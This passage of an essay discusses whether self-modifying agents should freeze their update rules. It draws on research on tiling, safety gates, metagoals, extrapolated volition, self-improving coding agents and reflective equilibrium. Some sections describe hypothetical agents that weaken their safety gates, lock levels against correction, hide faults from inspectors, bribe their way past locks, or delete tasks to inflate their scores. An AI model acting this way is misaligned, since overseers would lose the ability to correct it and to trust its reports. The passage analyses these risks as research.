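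Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every decision and no version of the agent has to trust another. Real agents have to work out some decisions as they go.

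An agent that chooses one action at a time may have a good reason to change. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-third chance of being green, it will press red, and it may do so both times. It would do better to become an agent that chooses whole policies. By the first theorem, it would have no reason to change again, so R would change once and then freeze.

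To prove that the one-action-at-a-time agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues assume that it never faces coordination problems like this one. They concede that its trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They also give a version with more detailed assumptions, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the one about how well the agent knows its own future choices. Any error in this knowledge adds directly to what the agent might gain by modifying itself, so the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the case of the Mars rover that might damage its computer by hitting a rock.

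Progress on this problem would make it easier for an agent to freeze its rule, because the agent could pass the rule on to any number of successors and be justified in trusting them. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* would rather avoid the problem, and prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, under which the rest of the system could still become very powerful. Designers who took this advice would freeze the top level themselves.

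### Changes that undermine learning

Even an agent that wants to keep learning may modify itself in a way that stops it from learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A change can raise the agent's utility on the evidence it has now but weaken the conditions it needs to learn from later evidence.

Their main example is a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. To apply it to values, suppose the number is how far away a person lives, and the program has to learn from a wise adviser's verdicts whether the woman should help that person. A polynomial of degree 1 gives a single cut-off distance. One of degree 9 can fit any ten verdicts at ten different distances, even if the adviser tossed a coin for each, so a perfect fit is no evidence of what the adviser would say about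 an eleventh person. But if the program gets utility for fitting the verdicts it has seen, it may raise the degree whenever that improves the fit.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the rules it could come to use, taken together. The guarantee is that enough examples will probably bring the agent close to the best of these rules, whatever process generates the examples. The capacity of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the set can fit whatever the verdicts on those cases, which is ten for polynomials of degree 9.

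An agent that loses the guarantee can still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that some agents will keep increasing their capacity without limit assumes a utility function that directly rewards capacity. The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from an unchanging source, which is rarely true of moral experience.

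The follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, suggests that an agent in this condition may treat each correction as a special case. If someone persuaded the woman to help one child abroad, she would help that child and no other, so her values would change but she would hardly learn anything.

The follow-up also includes a small experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same corrective training, the first improved by 0.50 percentage points on new examples and the second by 0.44. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the stated uncertainty in each figure is several times larger. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that self-modification makes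 agents harder to correct.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. The agent may adopt a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and the new rules stay within a capacity limit fixed beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the agent's true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10%, and the margin is 2 points, there can be at most ten changes. More data may justify a higher capacity limit and so allow further changes, but on any fixed set of data the changes eventually stop.

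The agent may also have a reason to weaken the gates, since they block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to alter, enforcing them from outside the agent, or letting the agent revise them only in ways that still limit its capacity. Under the last option, the agent could rewrite even the procedure that approves its changes, but the requirement to limit its capacity would have to stay. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

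## Designs that leave every level open to revision

Hibbard's filter, Dewey's rule P, and Wang and colleagues' capacity limit all stay as their designers wrote them. An agent that protects such a rule will protect any mistakes in it too. Some researchers therefore look for designs in which people, or the agent itself, can correct every part, including the part that makes the corrections. In such a design, v, R and M would all remain open to change.

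### Learning at every level

Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. It books one that leaves at four in the morning and has two changes, and he complains that this isn't what he meant. His complaint is mostly about how the assistant reads instructions. If the assistant learns only about flights, it will make the same mistake when he asks for the cheapest hotel.

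Demski wants machines to learn from corrections at every level. Designers who cannot write down what people value can have a machine learn it, but they then have to specify how it learns, usually with a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the machine's answers are. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski points out that nobody knows how to write a perfect loss function either. Designers mean something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but the formula defines exactly what counts as good. They could have the machine learn the loss function too, but they would then have to specify how it learns that, and so on at each higher level.

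In *Normativity* (2020), Demski proposes that the machine learn all the levels together, including what people value, how to find that out, and how to judge ways of finding it out. He compares this to learning a language. Children hear speech full of mistakes from adults who cannot state most of the rules they follow. Grammar books give some of the rules, but these have exceptions. Although no source is completely reliable, nearly every child learns the language, and some come to speak it better than their teachers.

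A machine in this position would have to treat all feedback as possibly wrong. Demski adds several requirements:

- It can reinterpret old feedback. If the assistant learns to read instructions less literally, it should reconsider what the man meant by his earlier complaints.
- It accepts criticism of its reasoning as well as of its results. If it reasons that the man would be easier to please if he cared less about sleep, he can object to that line of thought before it leads to anything.
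- It carries lessons from one level to another. People can comment on only a few levels, so the machine would otherwise learn almost nothing about the rest. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful both for guessing what the man wants and for guessing how to interpret his complaints.

The easiest way to handle criticism of reasoning is to add an overseer, a separate part that corrects the others, but then nothing corrects the overseer. Demski wants a level that also oversees itself, which he illustrates with two kinds of infinity. Ordinal numbers give positions in a sequence. The first position after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1 and ω + 2, so there is always room for another level on top. Cardinal numbers measure how many things there are. An infinite list has ℵ₀ entries, and adding one more still leaves ℵ₀. Demski wants a learner that is like ℵ₀, so that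 adding another overseer would make no difference.

### Recursive quantilisation

Demski's first attempt at an algorithm uses quantilisers, programs that deliberately optimise less than they could. A quantiliser has a value function V that ranks options, a source S of options that are probably safe, and a fraction p. Suppose S produces plans a careful person might make, and p is 5%. The quantiliser picks at random from the 5% of plans that V ranks highest. A program that always took the top plan might choose one that V badly overrates. The quantiliser limits this risk. If one in 100,000 of S's plans would be catastrophic, the chance that the quantiliser picks such a plan is at most 20 times as high, or one in 5,000.

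V, S and p could all be wrong, so Demski has other quantilisers choose them. Each quantiliser selects a package that contains a V, an S, a p and an answer for the user. To make a new package, the system draws three existing ones, takes V from one, S from another and p from the third, and uses them to select among possible packages. Each of those three packages was made from three others in the same way, so the process forms a tree.

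Demski looks for a mix of packages that reproduces itself, much as a population can keep the same proportions of blood groups from one generation to the next. Another round of selection would leave this mix unchanged, so it would represent infinitely many levels at once. Many such mixes exist, and the system's starting packages determine which one it reaches. People can comment on any level, and each comment changes the system's beliefs about which packages it should start from.

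Demski identifies two serious problems with this. A fixed procedure translates each comment into a change of belief. The system might learn a better way of interpreting comments in general, but it would still process the next comment by the original procedure. The rule for interpreting comments therefore can't be revised, though Demski wanted it to be.

The starting packages can also escape correction. A harmful package might select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults, and then disappear from the mix. People who examined the final mix would find no trace of it. If they knew about it, they could remove it from the starting packages, but the system would learn nothing general about packages of that kind. Demski considers defining the system directly in terms of self-reproducing mixes, so that there is no earlier stage where harmful packages could go unnoticed. However, he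 doesn't know how to find these mixes without running packages that may be harmful.

### Goals, metagoals and the measure of change

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) also rejects locked parts. He expects advanced systems to get around them, for example by bribing someone to unlock them. He would instead give a system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

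His metagoal for goal stability requires each change to be smaller than the one before, by at least a factor c that is less than 1:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. Suppose c is ½ and the first change has size 8. The later changes must then be smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, so the changes add up to less than 16. The system may keep revising its goals forever, but they will always stay within a distance of 16 from where they began.

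Goertzel's analysis uses the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a function that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. For example, F(x) = 0.5x + 1 halves every distance. Applying it repeatedly to 0 and to 10 gives:

0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, …

10, 6, 4, 3, …

Both sequences approach 2, which F leaves unchanged because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. According to the theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point leads towards it.

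Goertzel argues that a system with this metagoal will behave like a contraction on average, and so will approach a single equilibrium wherever it starts. He describes his proofs as rough sketches, and the metagoal alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium. It makes each system's own changes shrink, but a contraction must also bring different systems closer together. Suppose one system's goals start at 0 and move up by 1, ½, ¼ and so on, while another's start at 10 and move up by the same amounts. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.6, but their goals settle at 2 and 12, as far apart as they began.

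Goertzel then opens further levels to revision. In one version, the metagoal may change as well, as long as its changes also shrink. In another, the system may even revise d, because a more intelligent system might find better ways to compare goals. It measures each change to d using the version of d it had before the change. To analyse this case, Goertzel introduces a "super-metric" that never changes and that the system doesn't use.

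He expects the goals to settle in every version, and the metagoal and the measure to settle too in versions where they can change. Chance events may keep them fluctuating slightly. A system with this kind of metagoal could therefore start with all three levels open to revision and end with all three practically frozen.

Goertzel's alternative, moderated goal evolution, limits how fast a system's goals change without bringing the change to a stop. In one form, the goals may move by at most k in each interval. If k is 1 a month, they can be up to 12 units from their starting point after a year and 120 after ten years. The way the system changes becomes steady, but its goals can keep moving.

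For this form Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees under different conditions that a fixed point exists, but not that repeated steps lead to it. On a spinning record, for example, the centre stays fixed while every other point keeps circling it without getting closer. Goertzel expects the system to get close to a fixed point by searching intelligently among possible changes to itself. But when he lets the metagoal and the measure evolve too, he again concludes that changes at all three levels diminish, so it is unclear how much evolution would remain.

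### Wishes about how to extrapolate wishes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should start from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would act where these wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

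Yudkowsky's procedure for extrapolating people's wishes lets those wishes help determine how it extrapolates them. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The procedure would check whether Fred wants his desire to kill Steve to count before working out what he wants overall. Yudkowsky's phrase is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", where the second half refers to the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

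This looks circular, because the AI needs a way to extrapolate people's wishes before it can find out how they would want it done. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to supply the initial method. It only needs to be good enough to work out what people would want in its place, and that successor then takes over. The successor might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. If people would want no such system, the AI should shut itself down.

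Yudkowsky doesn't want the initial procedure to contain anything that would be hard to remove later. If it required a compromise for every change to its rules, people would have to reach a compromise to drop that requirement, and they might never manage to. For a similar reason, he rejects an initial procedure that extrapolates each person's wishes separately, under fixed rules for how they interact. People could move from a collective procedure to separate ones, but under separate ones nobody could rewrite the rules.

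Yudkowsky explains how this differs from an ordinary goal in *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message from June 2004. An AI could have a constant utility function that told it to do whatever extrapolated humanity would decide. It would then resemble the uncertain learner and have a reason to protect that function. Yudkowsky instead wants the AI to treat its own decision process as an approximation to humanity's, including in decisions about its own code. If humanity would decide to replace the AI, the AI should decide to replace itself. He admits he isn't sure how to define this formally.

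### Whether something has to stay fixed

The AI would still need to track what humanity would decide, at least until humanity decided otherwise. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that every self-modifying system depends on something fixed in this way, because one part of the system acts on another, and the part that acts must stay the same at least during the change. He calls the fixed part the "supplement", a term he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

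To make this precise, Perrier represents the update as an operation U, and looks for operations X that give the same result whether they come before or after it:

UX = XU

For example, suppose a program's state consists of two numbers, (3, 5), and X sets the first to zero. If U doubles the first number, applying X and U in either order gives (0, 5). If U swaps the numbers, swapping first gives (0, 3), while applying X first gives (5, 0). Doubling preserves the division of the state into a first and a second number, but swapping does not. The supplement consists of the operations that pass this test. The test detects structure that survives an update even when the parts change, as the first number does when it is doubled.

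Perrier focuses mainly on the tests by which a system recognises its own features. If the update cannot change these tests, the system is not fully in charge of its own modification, but if it can, the tests cannot guarantee that the system is still the same one afterwards. He proves that a self-description built from such tests will generally not stay stable either, except where the effects happen to cancel out. Similarly, if the woman revised what she meant by "consistent", she might later judge that her views had stayed consistent, but she would not know from this whether they were consistent by her earlier standard.

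The argument does not show that any particular part must stay fixed forever. Otto Neurath described sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others but can eventually replace every plank. An agent could likewise hold M fixed while changing R, then hold the new R fixed while using it to change M.

A commenter on Demski's essay raises a related objection. If a design is a formal system, it has assumptions it cannot revise. If it can revise everything, only physics limits it, so it is hard to see how it could embody any principles of rationality.

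Demski replies that a programmable computer also has a rigid structure, but one that assumes very little about which programs will run on it. Many theories of ideal learning assume more. Solomonoff induction, for example, can learn a very wide range of programs that predict its observations, but it cannot learn that Bayes' theorem is the wrong way to choose among them. Demski wants something between the two. If he is right, the fixed law that governs any closed system matters less than which standards of revision it protects from change.

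### What self-improving coding systems can edit

Researchers have built systems that rewrite their own procedures for self-improvement. These systems get better at set tasks and do not revise their values, but they show which parts of a system designers have been willing to let it change.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that uses experiments to judge whether a change is an improvement, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof. The system starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of agents. In each round, agents selected from the archive modify their own code, and the system tests the new versions on coding tasks. An agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at rewriting itself. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that the instruction for each change comes from a handwritten procedure that the agents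 cannot edit.

Zhang and colleagues made this part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 rounds, the median score on unseen tasks rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. Some of the early progress on the papers came from learning to give answers in the required format. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original meta agent throughout, the scores reached only 0 for the papers and 0.21 for the robot.

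They then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. An evolved meta agent, held fixed and paired with an original task agent, raised the score by 0.62 in 50 rounds. An evolved task agent with an original meta agent gained only 0.10, and two original agents gained nothing. Most of the benefit therefore came from changes to the procedure for making improvements. For example, the evolved meta agents had built themselves a memory. One entry records that the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far.

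*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another system, SICA, in which a coding agent can edit its entire codebase. The version that does best on a set of benchmarks makes the next round of edits. All three systems leave something outside the agent's reach:

| System | What the agent may edit | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its own code | the procedure that writes instructions for changes, and the benchmark |
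| SICA | its whole codebase | the benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | the task agent and the meta agent | the underlying AI model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the selection of agents to modify |

Adding a level does not remove this limit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) mentions MetaSkill-Evolve, a system in which a slow process improves the skill that governs a faster one. Zhang and colleagues observe that a further level of this sort only moves the problem upwards.

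Perrier cites the fixed benchmark of such systems as an example of a supplement. But the designers chose to fix the benchmark, so the example doesn't show that they had to. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping selection and scoring fixed makes their experiments safer and more stable. They also report preliminary results in which the system improves its own method of selecting agents.

Opening the scoring to revision would be harder. An agent that solves 17 of 50 tasks could get a perfect score by deleting the other 33. Designers would need a further standard to count this as cheating, and an agent that could edit that standard might change it too. In the main experiments, the hyperagents' R changes considerably, but the standard for judging the results stays frozen.

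### Whether the agent would close the open levels

An agent that judges the future by its present values has the same reason as the naive learner to prevent later revisions, even if its designers have left every level open. Recursive quantilisation does not obviously prevent this. Suppose that 10% of the packages contain a value function that ranks other packages highest if they contain it too, and that the system always selects from packages in their current proportions. When the system draws this value function, the new package will contain it. When it draws any other, suppose that the new package contains it only by chance, at a rate equal to its current share, which is 10% in the first round. After that round, its share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. After four more rounds, it is about 97%. People could still correct the system at any level, but they would have to notice the change and give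 the right feedback.

Moderated goal evolution creates a similar conflict within a single agent. The goals that Goertzel's system has at any given time would usually be better served if k were zero, so the metagoal has to outweigh this pressure. Goertzel says his argument could fail, for example, if the system puts too little effort into its metagoal or gradually finds ways around it.

An agent could also close a level to revision by accident. A commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* imagines a system with a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system accordingly, occasionally modifying itself too. The component might remove its own ability to make further good edits, though the commenter thinks designers could probably overcome this problem.

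Designers might forbid the agent to close any level to revision, but a permanent ban would itself be a rule that the agent could not revise. If the agent could revise the ban, it could lift it and close the other levels. So no design can leave every level open and also guarantee that they will all stay open. Designers who want the levels to stay open have to freeze at least the ban, or rely on the agent continuing to want them open.

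Yudkowsky would let humanity decide whether to make anything permanent. He guesses that the successor to his initial procedure will include a bill of rights, and that people may make it binding on every later system, even if they later change their minds. He refuses to write one into the initial procedure himself because he thinks that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

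## Whether freezing the rule fixes early and arbitrary standards

An AI that permanently adopted Yudkowsky's ten rights would keep the three wrong ones too. An agent that freezes its update rule takes a similar risk with the standards it has at the time, some of which it may have acquired by accident. If the woman first learned moral philosophy from a teacher who prized consistency, she may have given consistency more weight than she would have with a different teacher.

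### What makes a standard arbitrary

A standard can have an accidental origin without being arbitrary. People learn arithmetic from whichever teacher they happen to get, but that doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary. Yudkowsky's idea of a reflectively consistent degree of freedom suggests a better test. This is a feature with several possible settings, where an agent with any one of them would choose to keep it. By that test, a standard is arbitrary if an agent that started with a rival standard would have kept the rival.

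A standard can be arbitrary in this sense and still be good. Gandhi's opposition to murder is an example, because a murderer would also refuse a pill that changed his values.

If a self-improving AI doesn't understand general relativity or loses to people at poker, Yudkowsky expects it to overcome these failings as it gets better at understanding the world, even if nobody works on them in particular. He doesn't expect the same improvement to make an AI that wants paperclips start wanting human flourishing.

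He thinks some standards of reasoning are like goals in this respect. One example is a prior, the probability an agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky describes drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. A person who began by thinking every proportion of red equally likely now gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. A person who was sure the urn started with ten balls of each colour gives it a 7/11 chance, because seven of the remaining eleven must be red. After the same draws, the first person expects white and the second expects red.

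Yudkowsky also imagines beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. If asked why they don't change their method, they would answer that it has never worked before. They would keep their standard because, judged by it, past failure is a reason to expect success.

Freezing a standard makes a difference only if the agent would otherwise have replaced it. If the woman had frozen her rule before she thought about her mother, she would have kept a weight on consistency that she would otherwise have rejected on reflection. But her liking for simple principles, however she came by it, would have lasted without a freeze if every later version of her would have kept it. So a freeze mainly makes permanent the early standards that have not yet survived reflection. Arbitrary standards tend to last either way, unless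 an accident or another person changes them.

### Stopping by one's own test

Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, asks how a person seeking reflective equilibrium knows when to stop. She stops when she no longer has any urge to change her morality or the standards by which she revises it. At that point she is judging her morality by its own standards, without checking it against the values she began with. She knows only that the result is stable, and a cruel morality could be just as stable.

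Armstrong adds that mistakes are likely to stop reflection too soon. A person who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom must strike a complicated balance. If she drops one of these values, her task becomes much easier, and she is unlikely to take that value up again. Because reflection stays at any stable point it reaches, random errors are more likely to end it early than to prolong it. Armstrong also worries about people who become so enamoured of an imagined future that they overwrite their objections to it.

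None of this requires a frozen rule. The person who dropped a value could still revise her standards, but she no longer sees anything wrong with them.

People also drop values for reasons other than inconsistency. A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that most people in the West no longer put much value on honouring their ancestors. This value fits well enough with their others, but it takes effort to satisfy, and dead ancestors can't object when people neglect it.

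Armstrong suggests that designers could reduce errors, specify the right values in advance, keep the process close to its starting point, or work out what bad end points have in common and avoid them. Another commenter proposed a rule that no resolution of a conflict may make an agent's morality simpler, and Armstrong recalled having suggested something similar. But under this rule, someone who has one set of moral rules for people of his own race and another for everyone else could not adopt one set for all, because that would simplify his morality.

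### How the date of a freeze can matter

In this invented example, v measures how much the woman cares about strangers, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as she cares about her family. Her standard, s, is how strong a conviction must be before she builds on it instead of explaining it away. If v is above s, reflection strengthens her concern, and if v is below s, reflection weakens it:

v(t+1) = v + v(1 − v)(v − s)

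She starts with v at 0.5 and s at 0.60. The first step gives 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.10) = 0.475. She also lowers s by 0.05 after each step.

| Step | s | v before the step | v after the step | Where v ends if s freezes at this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.456 | 0.445 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.455 | 1 |

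If she freezes s at the fourth step, when v is just below it, her concern for strangers eventually disappears. If she waits until the fifth step, when s has dropped below v, she ends up caring about strangers as much as about her family. This reversal would be hard to predict from her values, because v moves by less than 0.06 over all five steps.

The date of a freeze can therefore affect where an agent's values end up. The example does not show that ending at 1 is better than ending at 0, or that later freezes lead to more concern for strangers. If she raised s to 0.50 at the sixth step and froze it there, v would again be below s and would fall to 0.

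Real reflection may also work differently from this formula, which drives v to one extreme or the other, so that a small change in s can have a large effect. If her rule were a contraction, it would lead to the same end point from every starting point. That end point could still depend on the date, but a small change in the rule would usually shift it only a little.

The formula also illustrates Armstrong's point about discarded values. If an accident set v to 0, it would stay there however she changed s, much as a hypothesis with zero probability never recovers. Even a partial decline could be hard to reverse. If v had fallen to 0.2 before she unfroze her standard, her concern would grow again only if she lowered s below 0.2.

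### Where simulated reflection ends

Beisbart and colleagues' simulated agent has fixed weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness, so its runs show how much can depend on the starting point when the rule is frozen. In the run that begins with five unconnected commitments, two theories that contradict each other are equally good end points. The agent reaches one or the other through random choices between equally good options, and then has no reason to move from it.

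Judged by its own score, the model rarely stops too soon. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended in a state with the highest possible score. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights at random, the figure was 88%. But the score is the agent's own standard, so these results do not resolve Armstrong's worry that reflection can meet that standard and still go wrong. The simulated agents also make none of the errors he has in mind.

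Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the same model on a much larger scale. He generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and arguments connecting them, and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. He counted only end states that had the highest possible score and in which the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. For 2,444 topics, each starting point led to exactly one such state. In 648 of these topics (27%), both starting points led to the same state.

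Agents that ended with different commitments often became easier to reconcile. The share of pairs whose commitments could all be true together rose from 7% to 31% after reflection. The initial share was low partly because an agent that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other agent, and reflection removes such contradictions. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

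For 30 of these artificial topics, Freivogel tried all 2,186 sets of commitments that do not flatly contradict themselves. A median of 870 sets per topic led to an end state he counted, but the median number of different end states was only 22, so most differences between the starting points disappeared. Still, every sentence in every topic appeared in at least one end state, and its negation appeared in at least one other. The starting commitments could therefore decide the answer to any question in a topic.

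Freivogel also varied the weights, which are part of R in this model:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs that reach the same end state | Median number of end states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

Freivogel thinks agents come to agree more because requiring a systematic theory rules out many candidates. An agent that froze its rule with a high weight on systematicity would probably depend less on its first opinions than one that gave a high weight to faithfulness, but it would still depend on its choice of weight.

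The weights never change during a run, so these simulations do not test whether freezing them later would lead to different results. The topics are also tiny. A realistic topic could easily have more than a hundred sentences, and Freivogel expects it to allow many more end states. His agents also never interact. He suggests that people who discovered they had reached drastically different equilibria would become suspicious and revise further, but he leaves open whether they would then converge or polarise. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's (2023) model, a community rarely converges on a few equilibria, even when each member reaches one.

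### Judging standards by other standards

An agent that never froze its rule would still depend on where it began, because it would have to use its early standards to decide how to revise them. Yudkowsky makes this point about reasoning in general. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, he can check how well it has worked so far. But he can expect it to keep working only if he already assumes that the future will be like the past. He also has to use his brain to judge how reliable his brain is. All reasoning has to start from some assumptions, and no argument could persuade something that had none.

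Yudkowsky thinks an agent can still question an assumption using all the intelligence it has, even if that intelligence partly rests on the assumption. It can also refuse to examine the assumption at all. He points out that people who give up their religion do not first empty their minds. While they still believe, they notice that nobody answers their prayers, or that the creation story makes little sense even on its own terms. An agent with a frozen rule might notice such things too, but they could not lead it to change the rule.

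Adding a higher level does not provide a neutral standard either. Watson (1975) raised this problem in *Free Agency* for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of what makes some desires more truly a person's own. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stay healthy. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with his desire for health if he wants that desire to be the one that moves him. Watson asks why this higher desire should settle the conflict, since it is just one more desire in it and the smoker may not care whether it wins. A desire about the higher desire would raise the same question, and so would every desire above that.

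Frankfurt had replied that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment, after which no further question remains. Watson calls this arbitrary if it only means that the person will not allow the series to continue. The same objection applies to an agent that freezes R, because even a firm decision to do so gives R no more authority than it had before.

In Watson's own view, a person's values make up the standpoint from which she judges the world. She can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, so she cannot reject them all at once. But she may have several standpoints and not know how to resolve the conflicts between them.

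The woman's values could correct each other because they conflicted in this way. Her wish to be consistent led her to help strangers, and later her love for her mother led her to give consistency less weight. If she had frozen that weight earlier, her wish to be consistent could still have changed how she treated her mother, but her love for her mother could not have changed how much consistency counted. She would have depended on the values she began with either way, but the freeze would have fixed in advance which of them took priority.

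In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that preferences about how to reflect deserve this kind of priority. If the method of reflection someone endorses requires her to give up something she cherishes, she may take that as a reason to doubt the method.

### Telling correction from drift

Leaving a rule open to correction also leaves it open to damage. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it, he may think of it as brainwashing, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith notes that somebody brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could also approve of the process. An agent's approval of its new standards is therefore weak evidence that they are an improvement.

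Freezing the altruist's rule would protect the rule from the novel, but it might not protect his values. If he froze a rule of trusting whatever moved him most, he would be permanently open to manipulation.

A moral realist can say that some of these agents are mistaken, whatever they think of themselves. If strangers matter as much as family, the woman is mistaken when her concern for strangers falls to 0, and freezing her standard too early caused the mistake. When two of Freivogel's end states contradict each other, they cannot both be right. But this would not settle when an agent should freeze its rule, because the agent would need to know whether its revisions were bringing it closer to the truth, and it would have to judge this by its current standards. Armstrong mentions that some realists might welcome a process whose end point is not defined by the agent's initial values, but adds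 that such processes have many end points.

Someone who does not believe in moral facts might say that the right standards are those the agent would have after ideal reflection. Carlsmith is drawn to this view, but doubts that any one way of reflecting is privileged. He considers several ways to choose:

- The agent could learn all the facts. But the facts do not say how to weigh simple principles against intuitions, and the order in which the agent learned them might affect where it ended up.
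- It could use whichever method it favours now. But it may be torn between several methods, and its present preference would then be beyond criticism.
- It could use the method it would favour after ideal reflection. But it would first have to know what ideal reflection was.

He has the same trouble deciding when to stop. If ten copies of him thought about a question for a thousand years, he would still wonder why it wasn't a hundred copies or a billion years. More reflection would not always reassure him. He imagines a civilisation of copies of himself that explores every question for as long as it likes. He would trust its early conclusions, but he would trust later ones less and less as the copies became too strange for him to understand.

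If Carlsmith is right, an agent cannot discover the correct date to freeze its rule and has to choose one. But the choice can still be better or worse by the agent's own standards. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake for him. An agent could likewise reduce its risk by freezing only the standards in its rule that nearly all its possible later selves would share, and leaving the others open.

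### Gains and risks of a later freeze

A later freeze gives an agent more time to correct early mistakes, but also more time to suffer damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an agent's rule contains one mistake. Each round of revision has a 20% chance of correcting it and, independently, a 2% chance of doing damage that no later round will repair. After n rounds, the chance that the rule is both corrected and undamaged is:

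(1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ

| Rounds before the freeze | Chance that the rule is corrected and undamaged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 11 | 73% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 50 | 36% |

The best time to freeze is after 11 rounds. If each round had a 10% chance of doing damage, the best time would be after five, and the chance of success would be only about 40%. If revision never did any damage, the agent would not have this reason to freeze.

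A real agent would not know these numbers and would have to estimate them by its own standards, so damage to those standards could also distort the estimates. If it kept a record of its earlier standards and why it gave them up, it might be able to reverse some of the damage.

Reflection also uses time and resources that the agent could spend on acting. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines a universe that can support 10²⁰ years of computation. Near the end, its inhabitants should stop improving their morality and use all their remaining resources to live by it. But if they learned that the universe would last another 10⁵⁰ years, they should start improving it again. They can do this only if the freeze is reversible. An agent that judges changes by its present values may not want to undo the freeze, even if it originally meant it to be temporary.

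Kaj Sotala, another commenter, doubts that values should ever settle, and notes that no society's values have done so yet. If people's values are adapted to their surroundings, they will keep changing as the surroundings do, and a rule frozen now might not suit the world later. He suggests asking how we would like values to change instead of where they should end up. A reply proposes that the world should not change faster than people's opinions of it, so that each generation more or less gets what it wants.

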